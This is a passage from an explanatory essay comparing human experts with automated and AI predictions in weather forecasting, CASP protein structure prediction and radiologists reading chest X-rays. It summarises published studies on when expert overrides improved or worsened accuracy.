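The rule adjusts slowly, so one odd day has little effect on its estimate of the model's bias. But suppose snow covers the valley and the model misses it, making its forecasts 8°F too warm every day from then on. After ten days the estimate has risen only from 3°F to 3.9°F, and it takes about five weeks to reach 5.5°F, half of the needed increase. A forecaster who sees the snow can make the full correction the same afternoon. Post-processing thus took over the easiest overrides, those that correct a steady bias, and left forecasters with the unusual cases.

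### Three decades of local forecasts

*The Performance of MOS in the Digital Age* (Ruth, Glahn and colleagues, 2009) compared the forecasts of local Weather Service offices with the MOS forecasts those offices had received several hours earlier. Both improved over three decades, but MOS improved faster. By 2007 it was nearly as accurate as the local forecasters for temperature and the chance of rain over the next two days. Ruth and colleagues, who worked for the laboratory that develops MOS, concluded that forecasters could also benefit from looking more closely at MOS when forecasting temperatures three and four days ahead.

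For daytime highs one to three days ahead, edits by offices in the central plains reduced the error of MOS by up to 26%, while edits by some offices in the mountainous West increased it by up to 31%. Part of the western result is an artefact, because the official forecast was for a square five kilometres across, whereas the MOS equation was fitted to the same thermometer used to measure the errors.

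Local forecasters did well in the summer of 2007. A known fault in how the main American model handled heat near the ground probably made MOS's forecasts of night-time lows worse, but the local forecasts did not seem to suffer. The fault gave forecasters a specific reason to distrust the MOS figures, much like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

### Forecasters against an average of MOS forecasts

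MOS equations exist for several weather models. Clifford Mass and Jeff Baars of the University of Washington tested whether forecasters could beat an average of the MOS forecasts. Their pilot study with Albright, *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, used forecasts for 30 US cities from July to early November 2003. Each city had its own forecast office, so the forecasters knew the local weather well. The table gives mean errors in degrees Fahrenheit.

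| Forecast | Forecasters | Average of four MOS forecasts | Best single MOS forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day's high | 2.04 | 2.10 | 2.39 |
| First night's low | 2.26 | 2.10 | 2.30 |
| Second day's high | 2.51 | 2.52 | 2.90 |
| Second night's low | 2.60 | 2.43 | 2.58 |
| All temperatures | 2.35 | 2.29 | 2.56 |
| After a jump of 10°F or more | 3.64 | 3.48 | 3.63 |

Forecasters were clearly better overall than any single MOS forecast, so an office that compared its staff with just one of them would have concluded that the edits were worthwhile. The average of the MOS forecasts was better than the forecasters on temperature, but by only 0.06°F. It was also slightly better on the chance of rain in all four forecast periods.

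The forecasters' errors rose and fell with those of the average. When the average was too cool in summer, the official forecast was also too cool, but by a little less, and in September both were too warm in the same way. Forecasters evidently started from MOS, knew the direction of its bias and corrected part of it. The average had the lower error, but it was not epistemically efficient relative to the forecasters, because they could predict some of its errors. They lost the benefit of those corrections through other changes they made.

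*The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* (Mass and Baars, 2005), the main study, covered 29 locations for a year from August 2003. The plain average of the MOS forecasts matched or beat the forecasters at nearly all of them. An average that gave more weight to the MOS forecasts with better records did even better. Compared with MOS, forecasters did best on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal for the season. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the last row of the table, because a 10°F drop after an unusually warm day can bring temperatures back to normal.

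### Rain and temperature at the Weather Prediction Center

Novak and colleagues asked the same question about national forecasters who had the best available models. Most of the authors worked at the center, so they had no obvious motive to play down what its forecasters added.

For rain, the measure was the threat score, which is calculated the same way as the critical success index for rapid intensification. A hit was a correct forecast of at least an inch of rain in 24 hours. Over two decades, the forecasters' scores for the first day were 20% to 40% better than those of the two main American models. From 2008 to 2012, they were 5% to 15% better than those of the European centre's model. But in 2012 the forecasters' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of an automated product that combined many models and corrected their biases. That product was ready about an hour before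 the forecasters' deadline.

The forecasters' advantage over single models was about as large on the third day as on the first. For heavy rain of three inches or more, forecasters significantly beat the European model on the first day in both 2011 and 2012, but by the third day they had no significant lead over any of the competitive models. The automated product matched them on heavy rain too.

For daily high temperatures, forecasters chose how much weight to give each model and then edited the result at 448 places. From 2007 to 2012, their preliminary forecasts were 4% to 5% more accurate than MOS forecasts released four hours later. In 2012, however, the bias-corrected average of the European centre's ensemble was significantly more accurate than their final forecasts for days five to seven. The ensemble was one of their inputs and had been available for nine hours when those forecasts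 came out. They lost accuracy by mixing in weaker models or making their own edits.

The best evidence for human skill comes from large changes. When forecasters changed the MOS temperature by 8°F (4.4°C) or more, they usually moved it in the right direction and cut the error by about 15%, compared with about 5% for small changes. Company planners' large changes to sales forecasts also did better than their small ones. But MOS was a weak baseline by 2012. A forecaster could make a successful 8°F change by noticing that the European ensemble disagreed with MOS, and a formula could do the same. Novak and colleagues accept that forecasters' large changes need testing against better guidance.

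They also describe edits that would be harder to automate with a formula. Sometimes one model predicts a tropical cyclone that no other model does, and a forecaster can remove that model from the blend before it distorts the combined forecast. Post-processing works less well in unusual weather because there are few past examples to train it on.

### What forecasters edit now

The Weather Service has since made automated guidance the starting point for the whole country. Its National Blend of Models combines forecasts from its own models and outside ones, such as Australia's, with post-processed versions of those forecasts, according to NOAA's *National Blend of Models*. A training module from UCAR, a consortium of American universities, cites Baars and Mass's work among the evidence that such combinations beat individual models and forecasters over long periods.

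Under an April 2025 agreement, all local offices in the contiguous United States start from the blend when forecasting the whole week ahead (NWSEO, 2025). They may still edit it for accuracy and use local tools for conditions such as lake-effect snow. The employees' union, NWSEO, agreed to this alongside a plan for reduced services at short-staffed offices, so accuracy was probably not the only reason for the change.

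How much forecasters edit depends on the lead time. In an April webinar, the National Weather Service (2026) explained that the blend now serves as the official gridded forecast for the contiguous states for days four to seven, with only minor edits by the Weather Prediction Center in consultation with local offices. Up to day three, local offices make their own edits. This division fits the older evidence fairly well, since forecasters did best on the first day and had fallen behind the European ensemble by the fifth.

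Mass (2024) argued on a blog that the service's forecasts had fallen behind those of private companies because its forecasters relied heavily on the blend, while the companies used better statistics and more data. If that is right, the service may need a better blend rather than more editing by forecasters.

Some of the blend's errors were also predictable. The National Weather Service's *Upgrade of the National Blend of Models (NBM) to version 5.0.14* (2026) describes a correction, issued in July 2026, for abnormal temperature and humidity values that occurred especially between seasons, near coasts and along the Great Lakes. Before then, a forecaster in Milwaukee in April had good reason to check the blend's figures closely.

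The effect of the remaining edits is harder to determine. The Weather Prediction Center has posted monthly charts comparing the blend with its forecasters' versions for days four to seven, but they are dated December 2019. NOAA has since begun running AI global models, including a 31-member ensemble, according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. No agency that runs such a model seems to have published a measurement of what its forecasters add to the model's everyday temperature and rain forecasts.

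### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

AI weather models learn from past weather, so unprecedented weather may expose their weaknesses. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, against HRES, the European centre's high-resolution physics model. They defined a record as a value more extreme than any in the same grid square and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, though one heatwave can account for thousands of these.

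Across all weather conditions, most of the AI models beat HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in the first few days. The AI forecasts were too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the models struggled to forecast values much beyond the most extreme in their training data.

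Another possible explanation is that these models, like the European centre's AI model that predicted low hurricane winds, give a single answer and so tend to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If a city has an even chance of reaching 38°C or 42°C and its record is 41°C, a model that predicts the average will forecast 40°C, which is below the record. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, so it will predict 42°C about half the time. Scoring only the days when records fell also ignores false alarms, much as the hurricane center's index for rapid intensification left out some of them.

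Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and ran other tests that counted false alarms, and HRES won those too. Zhang also co-authored a later study with more mixed results, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared HRES with three AI models on the weather of 2022. HRES won when the study scored only the records that occurred. At longer lead times it lost to all three on a measure that also penalised false alarms, though that measure can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. The models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes and differed mainly in how readily they predicted extremes. An earlier paper from the same group, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), found the AI models more informative in most settings.

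The most direct reply came from Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. They compared two AI systems, WeatherNext 2 and a version of DeepMind's GenCast, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble. All three were run as ensembles, so each gave a range of outcomes. They evaluated forecasts of whether a record would be broken using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the physics ensemble and GenCast scored 21% better. Post-processing improved the physics ensemble's score by only 14%.

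Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The result depends somewhat on which data the forecasts are checked against. The AI ensembles lost part of their lead and sometimes fell behind when checked against an older reconstruction of the weather. They led again when checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the stations' records were still hotter than every member of either AI ensemble. The study covered one year and only temperature, so it does not address Zhang and colleagues' findings on wind. It also did not test record cold.

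### Whether a forecaster could know when to distrust the AI

Knowing that an AI model runs too cool in record heat is of little use unless the forecaster can tell when a record is coming. A record in the HRES forecast could serve as the warning. Biegert and colleagues published error rates that show how well this would work. The table converts them into forecasts per 100 records that occurred, for HRES and for Aurora, the AI model with the fewest false alarms relative to its predictions. It pools forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

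| Type of record | HRES: correct / false alarms | Aurora: correct / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 53 / 99 | 27 / 11 |
| Cold | 51 / 43 | 35 / 10 |
| Wind | 38 / 62 | 10 / 5 |

A forecaster who always replaced Aurora's forecast with that of HRES would catch 26 more heat records per 100, but would also raise 88 more false alarms. For cold and wind, each extra record caught would come with about two more false alarms. These overrides would lower accuracy, though a city deciding whether to open cooling centres might still want them. A day or two ahead, there would probably be fewer false alarms for each extra record caught than in these pooled figures.

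Zhang and colleagues also looked at cases that forecasters can identify in advance, when HRES and the operational version of GraphCast both predicted a record. HRES was generally more accurate in these cases, so a forecaster could reasonably lean toward it, although such cases are much rarer than records.

The newer ensembles leave forecasters less to correct in heat forecasts. Heat records were broken 1.48 times as often as the physics ensemble's three-day forecasts implied, so a forecaster who knew this could have raised those probabilities by about half. For WeatherNext 2 the ratio was 0.97, so there was almost no overall bias to correct. Forecasters might still know of local exceptions, but Wessel and colleagues did not include human forecasts in their comparison.

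On 19 July 2022, London broke its July temperature record. Both 36 and 12 hours ahead, every member of the physics ensemble forecast too low a temperature, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial chance of temperatures close to the actual one. A forecaster who distrusted the AI because the heat was unprecedented, and used the physics ensemble instead, would have made the forecast worse.

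## Protein structure prediction and the CASP contests

Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested scientists' predictions of protein shapes against measured structures. Scientists can spend weeks on one prediction, whereas a weather forecaster has a few hours to improve on a computer's forecast. For much of the contest's history, entries with human input beat fully automatic ones, but by 2024 an automatic entry had the best results for single proteins. Expert groups still beat the standard AI system on some harder problems, mostly by using better inputs and more computing power.

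### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds long, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is easy to read from a gene. The shape, which largely determines what the protein does, is much harder to find. Laboratories usually measure it by passing X-rays through a crystal of the protein or by photographing frozen copies of it with an electron microscope. Structure prediction is the attempt to calculate the shape from the sequence.

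AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, relies heavily on evolutionary evidence. It searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences in a multiple sequence alignment. If two positions far apart on the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. A neural network combines this evidence with any known structures of similar proteins, called templates, and predicts the position of each atom. AlphaFold then feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it.

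### How CASP scores predictions

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, takes place every two years. Laboratories that are about to publish a new structure give its sequence to the organisers. Groups then submit up to five predictions, with their favourite first, before the structure becomes public. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structure.

The main accuracy score is GDT, the global distance test. Software lays the prediction over the measured structure and counts the amino acids that are close to their measured positions. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*, a review of the field, gives the formula:

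GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a small atom), and P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If a prediction has 60% within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and 100% within 8, its GDT is 83.75. Predictors consider a prediction that scores above 90 roughly as accurate as an experiment.

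CASP has two classes of entrant. Servers are automatic and have about three days to respond. "Human" groups have longer and may use any method, including their own judgment, published research and the servers' predictions. The gap in performance between the classes is only a rough measure of what experts add, because servers are also built using years of their designers' expertise. In addition, a human group may win because it had more computing time, or it may have used no judgment at all.

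### What DeepMind changed by hand in 2020

AlphaFold 2 won CASP14 in 2020 with a total of 244.0 on the assessors' scale, against 90.8 for the next group. Its median GDT was 92.4. DeepMind had entered it as a human group, but the automatic system produced almost all of the predictions without help, according to *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). Among the other entrants, human groups still led on the difficult proteins. Two manual methods from David Baker's laboratory and a group that refined another laboratory's server predictions finished ahead of the best automatic servers.

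One DeepMind researcher at a time, on a weekly rota, ran the system and checked each prediction. The researcher looked at AlphaFold's confidence, at whether its five predictions differed from one another, and at whether the distances it expected between amino acids matched those in its final structure. If something looked wrong, the team looked for a workaround. This usually meant changing the network's inputs or using a modified version of the network, then letting it predict again. Three proteins needed substantial work:

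- **A viral RNA polymerase, 2,180 amino acids long.** AlphaFold had trained on much shorter stretches of protein, and parts of its full-length prediction came out unfolded. The team predicted sections of the protein separately, using the alignment for the whole chain, and gave several of the results back to AlphaFold as templates for the full structure.
- **ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19.** The alignment had only 19 sequences. The team found five more, tried a version of the network that produced several alternatives, and mostly chose the predictions in which AlphaFold was most confident.
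- **LmrP, a protein that carries molecules across a cell membrane.** Proteins of this family switch between a shape open to the inside of the cell and one open to the outside. AlphaFold's five predictions were nearly identical, so the team used different templates to obtain the other shape as well.

The table shows how the changes affected GDT. The "final" system is the automatic version that DeepMind had by the end of the contest.

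| Protein | Original system | Submitted after changes | Final system |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA polymerase, average of nine sections | 76.7 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| RNA polymerase, worst section | 30.8 | 71.7 | 69.2 |
| LmrP, best of five predictions | 60.8 | 79.3 | 86.7 |

The interventions on these three proteins raised the average GDT of AlphaFold's first-choice predictions by 1.14 points compared with the original system, across all 92 protein sections that CASP scored. Most of the gain came from the RNA polymerase and ORF8. Smaller interventions on six other proteins made no difference to the scores.

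Compared with the final system, the manual changes added only 0.01 points. Most of the system's improvement came from training AlphaFold on longer stretches of protein, which solved the problem that the team had worked around by hand in the RNA polymerase. Statistical post-processing had similarly replaced the corrections that weather forecasters used to make most easily.

The figure of 0.01 probably understates what experts could have added to the final system on new proteins, because DeepMind had improved the system in response to failures on some of the proteins it later used for the comparison. Another unusual protein might have exposed a different fault. DeepMind also had an interest in showing that AlphaFold could work unaided, because the company was about to use it on huge numbers of proteins.

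The researchers knew that the protein LmrP had two main shapes, so they could submit alternatives to AlphaFold's original prediction, but they had no way to know which shape the laboratory had captured. They ranked the original prediction first. Their third prediction was the closest of all those submitted to CASP, because a large molecule in the laboratory's sample had held the protein open to the outside. Later measurements suggested that the original prediction also matched a real shape of the protein.

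### Single proteins after AlphaFold

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and the winning methods at CASP15 in 2022 all built on it. Groups improved the sequence alignments it takes as input or ran it many more times. For complexes of two or more proteins, one leading strategy was to add random noise to the network and generate thousands of predictions for each target, according to *Unmasking AlphaFold to integrate experiments and predictions in multimeric complexes*.

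At CASP16 in 2024, 125 human groups and 36 servers submitted predictions for single proteins. No group stood far above the rest, but Yang-Server, an automatic entry from Jianyi Yang's laboratory, had the highest GDT (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*). Because human groups outnumbered servers by more than three to one, we would expect a human group to come first even if the two classes were equally good.

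The official assessment, *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), combined nine measures of quality. The Yang laboratory's entries, including its server, took the top three places. One of the laboratory's methods removed floppy regions from a sequence and predicted the remaining fragments, much as experimenters trim a protein before trying to crystallise it. This step uses expert knowledge, but once it is part of a program, nobody has to review each prediction.

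The AlphaFold 3 server, DeepMind's public website for its 2024 model, came second when the assessors scored only each group's first-choice prediction. Its results were not statistically worse than the winner's. Yang-Server's advantage over it came mainly from making fewer poor predictions, rather than from doing better on the typical protein.

There was also little left to improve. Yuan and colleagues found that, for every protein, at least one group had predicted the overall fold correctly. In their comparison of targets of similar difficulty, the best predictions averaged 80.8 in 2022 and 81.0 in 2024 on a stricter version of GDT. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that predictions for most single proteins now agree with experiment about as closely as experimental error allows. If so, an expert who improved a prediction might not get a higher score.

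One protein, a long fibre from the tail of a virus that infects bacteria, did give experts a clear chance to help. AlphaFold tended to predict that the fibre was bent, but the MULTICOM group, from Jianlin Cheng's laboratory, knew that such fibres are usually straight. The group predicted the protein in three overlapping segments, which all came out straight, and joined them. The result was far better than the group's earlier, bent prediction. AlphaFold was therefore not epistemically efficient relative to people who knew about viral tails, since they could predict this error before seeing the measured structure.

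Other known biases are harder to correct. AlphaFold often predicts a long, straight helix where the real one has a slight bend. An expert who knows this still has to work out which helices are bent, where and by how much. Related proteins may not help, because they can lack the bend.

Experts and their software also had trouble choosing among good predictions. For many leading groups, the first choice was the best of their five only slightly more often than the 20% expected by chance. The most successful group ranked its best prediction first for 30 of 74 targets. A wrong choice matters little when the five are nearly identical, but sometimes they differ. On 12 single proteins, MULTICOM's own runs of AlphaFold 3 averaged a GDT of 83.8 for the first choice and 87.0 for the best of five, according to *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering and extensive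 model sampling and ranking in CASP16*. The AlphaFold 3 server averaged 83.0 and 84.0. MULTICOM's extra runs had produced better structures, but the group could not reliably identify them.

### Complexes, antibodies, RNA and proteins with several shapes

Experts have more room to improve on AI predictions when the problems are harder. The table compares the best CASP16 groups with the AlphaFold 3 server, using results from Kryshtafovych and colleagues.

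| Target | Best result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protein complexes | Yang-Server, slightly ahead of AlphaFold 3 | Better sequence alignments |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | The kozakovvajda group, but with poor scores on three of eight targets | Physics-based docking and many more AlphaFold runs |
| RNA | The Vfold group, ahead of AlphaFold 3 but still poor without a template | Physics-based modelling combined with AlphaFold 3 |
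| Small molecules bound to proteins | AlphaFold 3, comfortably ahead of every group | |
| Proteins with several shapes | Some groups ahead of AlphaFold 3, mostly with poor results | Various methods, often based on AlphaFold |

Antibodies are difficult to model because they do not evolve alongside the proteins they bind, so the alignment contains few clues about where the two touch. The kozakovvajda group made up for this partly with docking software, which fits the two proteins together in many positions and uses physics to estimate which fits are plausible. The group then refined the candidates with versions of AlphaFold. It is unclear how much of the group's success came from the docking and how much from the large number of attempts.

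Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found that AlphaFold 3 was slightly better for ordinary complexes than methods based on AlphaFold 2, but that the difference disappeared when groups ran AlphaFold 2 on a massive scale. During the contest, each account on the AlphaFold 3 website could run only 20 jobs a day. Yuan and colleagues suspect that this limit held back groups that depended on the website in the first stage, which may have affected the rankings.

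Most of the advantage over the default AlphaFold 3 server thus came from more computation, better alignments and added physics-based software. Experts designed these methods, but there is little sign that they improved many predictions by examining them and correcting what they disagreed with. The viral tail fibre was unusual, and the assessors called it the most extreme case of human improvement over the large pool of automatic predictions that CASP supplied.

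For small molecules, AlphaFold 3 had the best overall record, but it made a substantial number of large errors. For almost every target, at least one group had an accurate answer. Someone who could tell when to switch from AlphaFold 3 to another method would have beaten it easily, but no group managed to do so across the whole set.

Missing information about the target also affected predictions. In one stage of CASP16, the organisers did not tell groups how many copies of each protein the complex contained. One group guessed 12 copies of a bacterial enzyme when there were six, and also got the shape of the individual protein wrong. After learning the right number, it predicted that shape correctly. A biologist who knows the number of copies can supply it without judging AlphaFold's structure.

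### First results from CASP17

The organisers designed CASP17, held in 2026, around these weaknesses. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (2026) lists categories that include antibody complexes, RNA, proteins with several shapes and proteins with few known relatives. The results came out around the time of the conference in Rome, which began on 30 November.

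A team from Nankai University and China's National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single proteins, antibody complexes and complexes overall. The news agency Xinhua carried the team's account in an article by 毛 and 杨 (2026), *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. The team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel on a supercomputer and uses software to choose among their results. This approach seems to continue the methods that worked in 2022 and 2024.

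For complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA, the team reported first place among servers, which may mean that a human group scored higher. The article does not compare servers with human groups, so it does not show whether the gap between them has closed in the difficult categories. The assessors' detailed papers should make that clearer.

### AlphaFold's confidence score

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score is an estimate of how well the prediction would do on the local distance difference test, which checks whether an amino acid is the right distance from its neighbours. The network learned to make this estimate during training, when it predicted the shapes of proteins with known structures. Users generally treat scores above 90 as very reliable and scores below 50 as a warning not to rely on the predicted shape.

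When DeepMind first predicted one section of the RNA polymerase separately, for example, the average pLDDT was 37.5, and the GDT later turned out to be only 16.6. With a better alignment, pLDDT rose to 79.7 and GDT to 76.2. The team did not know the GDT figures at the time, but it was right to treat the low confidence as a sign of where to intervene.

Outsiders find it hard to beat AlphaFold's own confidence score. At CASP16, groups tried to pick the most accurate structure from about 8,000 predictions for each protein. Choosing by AlphaFold 2's own scores typically gave a structure 0.02 points worse than the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.05 for the best independent methods. An expert who distrusts a high-confidence region therefore needs a specific reason, such as knowing that the protein binds a molecule AlphaFold was not given.

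A low confidence score can mean that part of a protein has no fixed shape, rather than that AlphaFold has failed. The score describes the accuracy of each small neighbourhood, so two sections can both score well even if AlphaFold has placed them at the wrong angle to each other. AlphaFold provides a separate estimate, the predicted aligned error, for the relative position of different parts.

Confidence scores for the surfaces where proteins meet need more care. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) used past predictions to convert these scores into the probability that a predicted surface is good enough. Their method fits a curve in which a higher score never gives a lower probability. The resulting probabilities were reliable, so users can apply a simple statistical rule instead of relying on their own judgment.

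### Predictions compared with experimental maps

CASP compares predictions with finished structures, which are partly interpretations. In X-ray crystallography, a laboratory calculates a map of where the electrons in the protein are densest. A scientist, helped by software, then fits atoms into the map. Comparing AlphaFold's prediction directly with the map avoids treating the scientist's interpretation as the truth.

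In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold predictions with 102 experimental maps prepared without reference to the published structures. Many predictions matched the maps very well, but the average correlation with the maps was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the published structures. Some predictions were slightly distorted over their whole length, and others had sections at the wrong angle or individual side chains in the wrong place.

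The published structures had an advantage, because scientists had fitted them to data from the same crystals. A fairer comparison uses structures of the same protein in two different types of crystal. These typically differed by about 0.6 ångströms, while AlphaFold's prediction differed from the measured structure by about 1.0. Even where its confidence was very high, AlphaFold placed about 10% of amino acids more than 2 ångströms from their measured positions.

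This seems to conflict with the view that single-protein predictions have reached the limit of experimental accuracy. Part of the explanation is that Kryshtafovych and colleagues looked at the best prediction from any group, while Terwilliger and colleagues tested ordinary AlphaFold predictions. GDT also gives full marks to an amino acid that is 0.9 ångströms out of place. An error that small rarely matters to someone who wants to know a protein's general shape, but it can matter to a chemist designing a drug to fit the protein.

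### Overrides and new measurements

When a laboratory measures a protein and finds that AlphaFold was wrong, it corrects the prediction with new evidence rather than expert judgment. The measurement proves that AlphaFold made an error, but not that any expert could have predicted it. Similarly, a thermometer can show that yesterday's forecast was 3°F too warm without showing that a forecaster should have lowered it. The errors that Terwilliger and colleagues found are therefore a good reason to do experiments, but a much weaker one to let experts adjust AlphaFold's structures by eye.

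Evidence and judgment are harder to separate when an expert has some new data but not a full answer. For example, hurricane forecasters use both when they correct a model's wind speed after seeing aircraft measurements.

Structural biologists can also give the AI new data. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes software that fits an AlphaFold prediction to X-ray data, rebuilds the parts that do not match and uses the result to guide another prediction. The cycle then repeats, and each corrected prediction helps researchers interpret the X-ray data.

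Experimenters' structures can be wrong as well. Scientists using another method, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), estimate distances between atoms in a dissolved protein and work out a structure that fits them. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that AlphaFold's predictions for two CASP14 proteins fitted the raw NMR data as well as or better than the experimenters' own structures. For a third, very flexible protein, the experimenters' structure fitted better.

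In one of the two successful cases, researchers used AlphaFold's prediction to reanalyse the data and produced a revised structure with a GDT of 89 against the prediction. Some of that agreement is to be expected, since the prediction guided the reanalysis. But the revised structure also did better than the first published structure on other tests of fit to NMR measurements. An expert who had changed AlphaFold's prediction to match the first published structure would have made it worse, even though CASP's scoring would have counted the change as an improvement.

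## Chest X-rays read by 227 radiologists with and without AI

Weather offices and CASP record what experts submitted after consulting computer predictions, but rarely what the same experts would have submitted without them. This makes it hard to tell how much the experts changed their minds, or whether they were right to. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) made this comparison by asking 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays and randomly varying whether they saw an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average.

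### How the experiment worked

Most participants worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's hospitals. For each condition, the radiologists moved a slider to give the probability that the patient had it, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad conditions: airspace opacity, a cloudy patch in the lungs, and cardiomediastinal abnormality, an unusual appearance of the heart or the middle of the chest.

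The AI was CheXpert, a neural network published in 2019 and trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, none of whom were in the experiment. It uses only the image, reduced to 320 by 320 pixels, and gives a probability for each condition.

Radiologists normally also have contextual information, which here consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and any laboratory results. The notes ranged from a short account of the symptoms to the single word "Trauma". Even a brief history can help. A cloudy patch on the X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely, while its absence makes cancer more likely.

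The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. This two-by-two design lets the researchers measure the effects of the AI and the history separately, and test whether either changes the effect of the other. Agarwal and colleagues assigned the cases in three ways.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 159 | 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four ways |
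| Four readings | 33 | The same 60 patients in all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings of a patient |
| Before and after | 35 | 50 patients without the AI, then the same 50 with it |

In the single-reading design, radiologists couldn't remember a patient from an earlier round, but no radiologist read the same X-ray both with and without AI, so those readings couldn't be compared. The four-reading design allows that comparison if two weeks is long enough to forget the AI's prediction. Two weeks seems to have been long enough, because radiologists' answers moved toward the prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The before-and-after design avoids the problem of radiologists remembering the AI's prediction, but a second look might improve a reading by itself. All three designs gave similar results.

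Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai, who read every X-ray along with the patient's history. A condition counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%. The study used a panel because most chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious.

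### Effects of the AI's predictions and the patient's history

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Optimally combining a radiologist's unassisted probability with the AI's raised the AUC to 0.88, higher than that of 86% of them. The radiologists therefore had information that could have corrected some of the AI's errors, which matters for whether the AI was epistemically efficient relative to them.

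Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of each kind of information using the average gap between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict. When a radiologist gives a condition a 20% probability, the gap is 20 percentage points if the panel judged it absent and 80 if the panel judged it present.

| | Gap from the AI's prediction | Gap from the panel's verdict | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
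| X-ray only | 21.2 points | 22.6 points | 154 seconds |
| Change from adding the AI | −4.0 | +0.3 | +6 seconds |
| Change from adding the history | −0.1 | −0.9 | +8 seconds |

The radiologists moved almost a fifth of the way toward the AI's predictions, but on average they came no closer to the panel. Allowing for chance, the AI's true average effect could plausibly range from an improvement of about 0.5 points to a deterioration of about 1.1, so the experiment rules out a large average benefit. The patient's history brought radiologists 4% closer to the panel, a small but statistically significant improvement. Having both the history and the AI's predictions added nothing beyond their separate effects.

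Seeing the AI's predictions had an average effect on radiologists' accuracy close to zero, because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a probability below 20%, but less accurate when the probability was between about 20% and 60%. Too few cases had high predictions to measure the effect there reliably.

Sorting cases by the radiologist's own confidence gives a similar result. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure but made those who had been confident that a condition was absent less accurate. Part of this pattern would probably appear without any AI, because readings vary. A radiologist who gives a healthy patient a 2% probability on one reading will often give a slightly higher figure on the next. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem because that prediction is the same each time.

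### Combining two readings of the same image

People with more information should do better on average if they use it correctly, so the harm from uncertain predictions needs an explanation. Agarwal and colleagues propose one that depends on how a radiologist should combine two opinions drawn from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients like this one have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. A reading's likelihood ratio is how many times as common the reading is among patients with the condition as among those without it. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. In this invented example, the likelihood ratio is 4 for the radiologist's reading and 6 for the AI's.

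| Evidence used | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Radiologist's reading | 1 × 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Both, treated as independent | 1 × 4 × 6 | 24 to 9 | 73% |
| Both, with a true joint ratio of 7 | 1 × 7 | 7 to 9 | 44% |

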